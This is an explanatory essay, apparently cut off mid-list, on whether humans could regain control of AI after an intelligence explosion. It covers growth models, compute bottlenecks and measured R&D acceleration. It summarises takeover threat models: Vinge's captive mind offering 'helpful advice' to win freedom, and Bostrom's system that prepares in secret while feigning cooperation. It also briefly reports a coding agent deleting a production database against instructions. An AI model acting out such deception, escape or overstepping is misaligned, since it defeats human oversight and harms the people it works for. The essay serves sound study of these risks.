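# Whether an Intelligence Explosion Would Make Loss of Human Control Irreversible

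## What the claim says and where it comes from

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI-driven AI research makes years of progress in months or less. Writers usually propose that this would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which build better ones still. The process might end in superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Some writers hold that if people lost control of AI systems during an intelligence explosion, they would never get it back.

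The claim is that loss of control would be permanent, which is separate from the more familiar worry that it will happen at all. Someone can think loss of control is unlikely but would be permanent, or expect it to happen and expect people to recover from it. Most versions of the claim also assume some failure of alignment, the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend or value. A superintelligence whose aims included keeping people in charge would presumably do so.

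### From Turing to the "point of no return"

Around 1951, Alan Turing made two contrasting remarks on the subject. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he supposed that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. (*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that the machines never take control in the novel.) In the milder remark, quoted by Wilks in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that the species would still feel greatly humbled. Turing did not say in either remark whether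 people could take control back.

The idea of an explosion comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had a machine good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" would clearly follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought this could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In this early account, people choose the machines' aims before the explosion, and Good described no later point at which they step in.

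Six years later, Good (1965) gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

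People who quote the passage often drop the proviso, as Gizmodo noted in an article on the paper. The proviso is odd because it relies on people learning how to control the machine from the machine itself, and Good offered no other method in case the machine was not docile. He was not a pessimist, though. The paper opens by stating that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, and mentions only in passing the "opposite possibility", that the human race will become redundant. He also thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

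Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought Good had described the runaway but not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He described the change as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He expected containment to fail, and compared the machine to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he thought, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The alternative is to build rules into the machine's mind, but Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition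 would then favour the dangerous versions.

The captive in the house is an example of what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind like ours running very fast. He thought strong superhumanity would be something else, which humans would find hard to describe. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's life. His essay already contains most of the modern claim. Vinge saw some hope at the start of the process, because people initiate it and can set the initial conditions. He compared this to the small disturbance that sets off an avalanche, but admitted that people may not know what the right nudge is. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

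Recent statements are blunter about permanence. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) writes that an explosion "marks a point of no return" and that if humanity loses control of AI systems then, regaining it will be impossible. She presents this as part of what the term implies, along with a discrete trigger and very rapid growth. A definition can stipulate that a process is fast, but the claim that people could not recover from it is empirical and needs its own argument.

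### What counts as losing control

Loss of control here means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems that shape their future. Official definitions differ most on whether recovery is possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes scenarios in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

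On a literal reading of the European wording, loss of control has already happened. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, give the example of a coding system that wiped a company's production database after users had told it to change nothing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that even a chatbot circumventing a guardrail is technically a loss-of-control event. The older literature treated control as a threshold that a sufficiently capable system either crosses or does not, while newer work mostly treats it as a matter of degree.

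The Apollo taxonomy is the most developed attempt to mark the degrees. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted some official definition of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They placed these on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting the process it has already set going. They then divided the space into three bands:

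- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. The upper boundary is about $1.4 billion in losses, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. None of the 12 scenarios falls in this band.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight scenarios fall here.
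- Strict loss of control covers events that are maximally severe and permanent. Four scenarios fall here, and all four end in human extinction.

The taxonomy is less helpful on the question of permanence than its top band suggests. Stix and colleagues define persistence in terms of stopping a harm that is under way. They compare this to interrupting a row of falling dominoes, which does not include standing the fallen ones back up. They also used the same economic estimate for both axes, so a scenario's position on the persistence scale only repeats its severity. They excluded human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature. Their chart therefore has no place for a world of healthy, comfortable people who never again have a say in where civilisation goes, although that case matters most for the claim about irreversibility.

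*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) says the literature rarely defines control before discussing its loss. The paper defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense always belongs to somebody and exists at some level. For example, a firm may lose control of one AI system while the society around it can still regulate, replace or ban such systems. The paper also points out that people can lose control without any machine gaining it, if there is enough disruption. The claim that the loss would be irreversible concerns the highest level, humanity's ability to choose and change the direction of civilisation.

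### Three meanings of "irreversible"

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the clearest test for permanent human disempowerment, which it treats as distinct from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and as something that could coexist with survival and material prosperity. Disempowerment is permanent when humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic means of restoring it. Heavy dependence on machines does not meet this test, and neither does temporary delegation or a temporary interruption of control. People routinely hand decisions to others while keeping the power to revise the arrangement.

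The word "irreversible" can mean at least three things, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from failing to distinguish them. It can mean that nothing anyone did could undo the loss, as with extinction, which would leave nobody to return control to. It can mean that the loss could be undone, but not by people. For example, the machines in charge could hand control back, or an opponent with resources that humanity no longer had could take it from them. It can also mean only that recovery would take a very long time, perhaps several centuries, but would remain possible throughout.

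The Safety Report's phrase "extremely costly or impossible" covers both recoverable and unrecoverable cases. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the same definition but treats the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" as critical. According to its footnote, outcomes where regaining control is impossible may vary in severity, from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, but they are locked in indefinitely.

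The test that Sienicki and Sienicki propose uses the middle meaning, because of the word "realistic". It doesn't require proof that reversal would break a law of nature, but a machine regime that people overthrew after a thousand years would not count as irreversible. A case is harder to classify if the only hope of recovery is that the machines might choose to give control back. It seems fairest to say that people then have no means of their own to recover control, and that the loss is irreversible for them even if it later turns out not to have been permanent.

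Sienicki and Sienicki's test requires anyone who claims that the loss of control is permanent to explain why the routes to recovery would stay closed. Under this rule, neither a failure to recover by some date nor a low estimated chance of recovery proves permanence.

### The argument in four conditions

Suppose an intelligence explosion is under way and people have lost control of the systems driving it. The usual argument that this loss would be irreversible relies on four conditions.

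1. The gap between machine and human capability opens faster than people can react. More exactly, important new capabilities come into use at shorter intervals than people need to assess them and put an adequate response in place. How short those intervals could get is a matter for growth models, which relate research effort to progress.
2. The lead in capability turns into power that nobody can contest. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. Here the rivals would include governments, armies and other AI systems.
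3. People cannot correct the faults in the systems that hold power. They cannot retrain, repair or shut down those systems, and the systems do not correct themselves in the direction people would want.
4. The order that results does not decay. This is lock-in: who rules, or by what values, stays stable for a very long time and resists change.

Each condition rules out a different way for people to regain control. If they have time, they can intervene before the gap is too wide. If they or their allies still have power, they can fight or bargain. If they can correct faults, they can repair the machines instead of having to defeat them. If the order decays, they may be able to wait it out, provided they are still alive and able to run things by then.

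The takeover version of the argument needs all four conditions, since without any one of them people would still have some way to keep or regain control. Speed explains how people would miss the chance to intervene, and uncontestable power explains why they could not win control back soon afterward. The permanence comes mostly from faults that nobody can correct and an order that does not wear out. An order that took fifty years to form could last as long as one that formed in a week. This is roughly why Sienicki and Sienicki hold that neither recursive improvement nor acceleration is necessary or sufficient for an existential catastrophe. The claim about an *explosion* does require speed, but someone who rejected that condition would still have to consider whether people could lose control permanently through a slower process.

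The first of two companion claims is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many small delegations to AI, with no single seizure of power. Chin and colleagues summarise the best-known account, by Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in which the economy, culture and the state each drift away from human preferences because the incentives that once tied them to people have changed. This is an independent route to loss of control that doesn't require a sudden gap. For the loss to be irreversible, people would still have to lose the means of correcting the arrangement, and the arrangement would have to last.

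A piece of bookkeeping in Sienicki and Sienicki keeps the routes apart. They write the total probability of a permanent, existential outcome as a sum:

P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without catastrophe)

Q is the chance of avoiding every permanent outcome once an AI-mediated, civilisation-scale catastrophe has happened. The product separates how likely the disaster is from how likely it is to be final. The last term covers cases with no such disaster, including gradual disempowerment, and would also include a swift but bloodless takeover. They assign no numbers to these terms. A good argument for recovery after a catastrophe raises Q but does not change the last term.

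The other companion claim is that superior minds could be beyond human understanding. Philosophers call a mind's inherent inability to grasp certain concepts cognitive closure. An alien concept is one that matters to a machine's reasoning and that humans could never understand. Vinge's fast-running dog illustrates the same worry. Failing to understand machines would not by itself mean losing control. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about even without direct control over AI systems, and people already rely on a great deal that they do not understand. But incomprehension would matter to the argument in two ways. People would struggle to correct a fault in reasoning they could not follow, which supports the third condition. And if the decisions that steered civilisation depended on alien concepts, people would be unable to exercise authority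 over those decisions even if machines sincerely offered to hand it back.

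## How quickly machine capability could outrun human reaction

The first condition concerns how fast AI improves relative to how fast humans respond. Growth models cover only AI improvement, but they are still worth working through because many disagreements about intelligence explosions are about the values of one or two numbers in the same short equation.

### The feedback loop

AI systems already do some of the research that produces their successors. As they get better at it, they add to the research workforce, and a larger or more capable workforce produces better systems sooner. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on this feedback loop in software, meaning algorithms, data, code and training methods. A company can use an improved system for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of construction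 and manufacturing.

Automated researchers could far outnumber human ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. On one benchmark of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers that leading AI companies employ. The estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and it assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

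A huge workforce doesn't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find as a field advances. To weigh the two effects, Chan and colleagues use an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the pace. If it is below 1, doubling the labour less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

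Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that labour depends on the software itself: E = kA, where k is a constant. If the improvements make systems cheaper to run, this is simple arithmetic, since the same chips can run proportionally more of them. If the improvements make each system more capable instead, the proportional link is an assumption, and Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable". Substituting kA for E gives

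dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. When r is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner. When r is 1, the pace stays the same, and when r is below 1, progress slows even though machines are doing all the work.

For actual values, Chan and colleagues turn to Ho and Whitfill (2025), who estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI and got central figures between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β = 0.39. Every time A doubles, the growth rate goes up by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. A tenfold growth rate needs about 8.5 doublings. Recent estimates put the current doubling time at about 4.5 months, counting software improvements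 alone. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. The 90% credible interval for r runs from about 0.73 to 2.09 in one subfield, from 0.38 to 2.71 in another, and from 1.07 to 3.21 in the third. Two of these intervals include values below 1, at which each doubling takes longer than the one before. With β at 1.01 and r at 0.73, for example, each would take about 21% longer. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting the people who had published in each field, which is a rough proxy. Computing power was growing very fast in the years the data cover, so some of the progress that the model attributes to researchers may have come from chips. Chan and colleagues say this would bias r upward, but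 they also list reasons why r might be too low, such as the omission of gains made after a model's initial training.

The λ of 1.40 is odd because λ is at most 1 in the standard version of the equation, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which suggests that something else was growing alongside them. Lowering λ to 1 without changing β would put r at 0.99, just below the threshold of 1. But refitting the equation to the same data would probably lower β as well. If r stayed at its original value, progress would still reach the tenfold pace, but after about 23 months instead of 17. The forecast therefore depends mostly on whether r is above 1, which the existing data cannot settle.

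### Why the curve need not go vertical

If the worked example continues past the tenfold mark, the equation gives an absurd result, infinite software quality after about 19 months. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so even endless doublings add up to a finite time. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone working in the field expects one, and his paper explains where the equation goes wrong.

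The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a real feedback loop moves in steps. Somebody, or some system, has to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the one after. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. Suppose the nth trip takes a time T_n and improves capability by ΔA_n. He proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two things are true:

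- The generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total.
- The improvements ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … add up to infinity.

If only finitely many generations fit before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, then the total on that date is finite. A singularity therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so generation time has to shrink towards zero, and fast enough. Generations that take half a year, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, all fit inside one year. If they instead take a year, then a half, then a third, then a quarter, they never all fit, because the total time grows without limit. If generation time has any minimum above zero, there is no singularity, however large the improvements.

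The size of each improvement hardly affects whether a self-improvement loop reaches a singularity. Ord compares two loops. In the first, each generation multiplies capability A by 2^A, but generation times shrink only as 1/n, so the loop never reaches a singularity. In the second, each generation adds only 1/n to capability, but generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the loop does reach a singularity.

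Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time. A new generation of chip-making machines takes decades to develop, and a better method of initial training takes months. An AI system can take just seconds to rewrite the code that surrounds it, but that code is a small part of what makes a system good at research, so the gains from rewriting it repeatedly would soon run out. The path he finds plausible is a period of rising growth rates while AI shortens generation times, then steady exponential growth at a much higher rate, then a plateau.

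The two papers use r for different quantities. Ord's r is the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β, whereas Chan and colleagues use r for λ/β, as this report does throughout. Both happen to be about 1.39 with the average figures above, but if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, Ord's r is 1.3 and λ/β is 2. Both cross 1 when λ equals β.

Ord says that none of this makes an explosion safe. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, there would be a decade of progress every year, which might be too fast for people to react.

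His results also show that an explosion in progress would be hard to recognise. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the entire future course of the loop, so no measurement over a limited period can prove that one is coming or rule it out. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be alarming, but it would not prove that a singularity was coming. People who wait for conclusive evidence before acting may not get it in time.

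### What could slow the loop

The simple model includes only labour and ideas. Chan and colleagues discuss four things that could hold the loop back even if r is above 1.

The most contested bottleneck is computing power, or compute. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu fitted two models to data from leading AI companies. In one, labour and compute were substitutes, so extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In the other, which accounted for the growing size of the largest models, they were complements, so millions of new AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips to run their experiments on. Chan and colleagues take the evidence to mean that an explosion through software alone is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion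 to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this limit, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training by the same proportion. It is unknown whether experiments do have to grow that way, though researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs.

Scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic describe the role of compute differently. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go along with access to compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less training compute than outsiders had supposed. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most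 important resource" for AI research. The two accounts are consistent if compute matters mainly for running experiments, in which case a self-improvement loop with a fixed stock of chips could stall.

Data is another limit, because on current trends the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have worked around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are correct. The method also suits AI research fairly well, since a system can try a change and see whether it helps. It is less suited to biology, where answers have to be checked in laboratories and clinics. An intelligence explosion might therefore leave machines far ahead of people in some fields but not in others.

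Tasks that machines cannot yet do would also limit the pace. Amdahl's law says that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did 90% of research work instantly and people still did the remaining 10% at the old pace, research would go only ten times faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a mild case, in which human review of the company's code became the bottleneck as AI systems wrote more of it. But such bottlenecks move as automation spreads. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and colleagues (2026) in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce explosive growth despite them. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

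The last constraint is training time. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more. If every improvement needed a new run that long, a company could complete only about four generations a year, however capable its systems were. Developers can repeatedly improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but it is unclear how far either can go. In practice, training time would most likely set Ord's minimum generation time.

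### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Philosophers argued over these questions before there was much to measure. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), gave the argument for an intelligence explosion its standard form. He supposed that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine somewhat better than its human designers could then design one better by a similar proportion, and the series would end in a system as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers accepted that diminishing returns could break the series, and he allowed decades for its final stage.

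David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is the fullest reply to the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude. Thorstad argues that such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect the growth to fail. Ideas get harder to find. For example, keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. One slow component can hold back a whole process, and physical resources run out. Where people have measured the returns to hardware, as in chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear growth in performance. He concludes that Chalmers, and Nick Bostrom after him, did not supply the evidence the claim needs.

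Ideas do get harder to find, but that doesn't settle whether an intelligence explosion would occur, because the growth model already includes this effect as β. Thorstad's chip example shows that progress needs more and more researchers, and the premise of an intelligence explosion is that progress would supply them. The outcome depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the number needed, which r measures.

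The chess example has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the choice of scale. Ord points out that Elo, the scale used to rate chess players, is logarithmic. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same progress is linear on one natural scale and exponential on another, and there may be no fact about which scale is right. This counts against Thorstad, but it is just as much a problem for Chalmers, whose "proportionate" increases also need a scale.

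Thorstad's strongest points concern physical limits and the burden of proof. Almost everyone accepts that growth must level off, and Ord lists several ceilings well short of perfect intelligence, including the limits of silicon chips and of neural networks. But growth could still level off far above human intelligence. Condition one also requires much less than the claim Thorstad attacks. A few years of progress at ten times the normal pace, followed by a plateau, would not count as a singularity by his definition, but it could still leave institutions far behind. That smaller claim can now be supported by more than philosophical argument.

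### Where the measurements stand

Most of the figures come from the companies doing the research, and they vary a lot in what they show. Anthropic says that by May 2026 its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

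Its experiments are more informative. In one, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

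Another experiment tested research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, and asked models what they would have done next. Another model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. The sample favoured the models, because Anthropic had deliberately picked human mistakes. On 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

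The share of research work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision is the figure most relevant to full automation. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic it rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, which still left about three-quarters of the work needing closer human involvement. OpenAI's data also suggest that its agents still rely on people. More than half of the successful tasks that took them between four and eight hours needed at least one human intervention, Fortune (2026) reported, and people still set the research priorities.

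None of these figures measures how much faster the models themselves are improving. The best evidence on that comes from METR, an independent evaluator that spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

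The estimate is imprecise and comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

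A doubling of pace is a large change, but it does not show that r is above 1. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her conclusion depends mostly on the acceleration compounding, which a stretch of fast growth does not establish because, as Ord argues, such a stretch fits many different futures. In September, Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains had not yet reached the level an explosion would need, though newer systems were probably getting close.

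Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated progress, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. The pace surprised even specialists such as the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).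 Mowshowitz writes that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include the company's unreleased models, which the public and most governments cannot see.

### Stopping distance

The speed of AI progress matters to loss of control because AI systems keep improving while people detect a dangerous capability, agree that it is dangerous, choose a response and carry it out. Similarly, a car keeps moving at full speed until its driver brakes, so at twice the speed the same driver needs twice the distance to react.

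The effect is much worse for exponential growth than for cars. If a response takes a time R and capability doubles every D, capability will have grown by a factor of 2^(R/D) before the response takes effect. At the 4.5-month doubling time in the worked example, software quality would grow about 2.5 times during a six-month response. At twice that pace it would grow about 6 times, and at ten times the pace about 10,000 times. Bottlenecks would probably slow growth well before it reached the last figure, and software quality is not the same thing as danger. Even so, a response time that is tolerable now could become far too long if growth sped up.

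METR's own assessment is a fair guide to how long the first step takes. It took eleven weeks, which is quick for an outside investigation of a large company. If progress were ten times faster, eleven weeks would bring about as much of it as two years did at the old pace, and the report would describe systems that were long out of date.

Rapid progress also creates risks beyond how far capability advances before people can react. Ord expects it to bring bigger jumps in capability between successive released models, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. He also expects a leading developer to pull further ahead of a rival who is a few months behind, though how much power such a lead would give is a separate question. If automated research passes a fault from one system to its successors, faster progress would also give people less time to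 find it.

People can react faster than they do today by preparing responses in advance and using AI to speed up some of them. Chan and colleagues think that in cybersecurity attack and defence could both move at machine speed. They are less hopeful about biology. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Even very capable systems might need months or years for experiments, supply chains and construction to turn new knowledge into new technology. Capability in the laboratory could therefore advance faster than anyone could react while the rest of the world changed much more slowly, and the time available for a response would depend on whether the danger came from inside the laboratory or outside it.

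Stopping distance measures how far things go before people can respond, not whether they can recover afterwards. Ord and most others expect that an explosion would end in a plateau. A response that took ten years would be hopeless during the explosion but might work well after it, provided that people still had the means to carry it out. A higher value of r would not show that they had lost those means.

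### Choosing the pace

These calculations take the pace as given, but people decide when to start a training run and how much research to hand over to machines, and some of them now say they would like to go more slowly. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share a set of safety bars, and he wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce them. In the same essay, he says OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

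Anthropic is in a similar position. It says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It adds that verification would be hard, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer who secretly continued could take the lead. If one company paused alone, that would mostly change who was in front. The case for a slowdown is strong if the stopping-distance argument is right, but no single developer can bring one about.

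On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate (The Next Web, "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get"). This would give people time to react before capability increased further. Pachocki suggested setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

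Kaplan replied four days later. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The first objection seems the most serious, because a limit on perplexity does not limit the pace of the loop if a model can become much better at research while its perplexity barely changes.

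That is a reason to measure more things, and there are other proposals. Ord suggests that leading laboratories report their generation times, and mentions limits on how much capability may increase in a month. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways of pausing particular research workloads inside data centres. Any of these could prevent the first condition from being met, but it would have to be in force while people still decide when the next system goes into training.

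## Whether greater intelligence brings power that people cannot contest

The second condition of the argument is that an AI system's lead in capability over humans turns into power that no government, army or electricity supplier can contest. A system in a company's data centre could outclass every human researcher while these institutions carried on as before.

### From a lead to a singleton

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the standard account of how a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, or dominance over every rival. Whether one does depends on how long machines take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the transition takes days, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else has started. Rivals can keep up over decades by copying, spying and hiring away staff. Bostrom thought a transition lasting months or years could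 go either way. In past technology races, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union.

To gain power that people cannot contest, a system would have to turn its general ability into skills that matter in a conflict. Bostrom listed six: improving one's own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. A system could use one of these to acquire the others. For example, a system that excelled only at hacking could steal computing power and use it to improve itself. In Bostrom's takeover story, people first build a system that relies on them for its improvements. The system becomes better than they are at improving it, prepares in secret while appearing to cooperate, and acts openly only when it is strong enough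 not to need secrecy.

The result might be a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single top-level decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its position. A world democracy could qualify, as could a machine or a tyrant. A large advantage doesn't automatically produce a singleton. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not try to take over the world. Bostrom argued that human governments hold back for reasons that might not apply to a machine. Governments dislike staking everything on one move, are unsure how it would turn out, and need their members to agree.

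*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a similar sequence of events, drawn from experts' public statements. Automated research widens a small lead until nobody can catch up. The leader then develops weapons and defences that stop its rivals from retaliating, including missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Finally, it uses or threatens force to shut down every other AI programme.

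People who hold this view assume that the winning country still controls its AI. Another group largely agrees with them about how fast AI will advance and how much power it will bring, but expects the machines to escape control. Many who want to win the race and many who want to call it off therefore accept the second condition. A third group rejects it, expecting AI to take over much of people's work without letting anyone overpower everyone else.

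The argument that a lead in AI could let a system take over needs one more step than the same argument about a nation, because the system would have to defeat its own developer as well as the developer's rivals. A company can be ahead of its rivals without its system having an advantage over the company, whose staff have physical access to the chips the system runs on.

### The gorilla analogy

Many people find the second condition obvious because of a comparison with gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide, because people are more intelligent. If machines became more intelligent than people, our future might depend on them in the same way. Bostrom used this comparison at the start of his book, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell named it the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019).

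The comparison with gorillas shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one that bears it no ill will, and gorillas have no way to regain that control. But this is a single case, and it differs from that of AI in at least four ways.

- Gorillas did not build humans, train them or decide when to switch them on.
- Brains were not enough. Humans lived alongside gorillas for most of their history without threatening the species, and an unarmed person is still no match for one. Human dominance came from knowledge and tools that built up over many generations.
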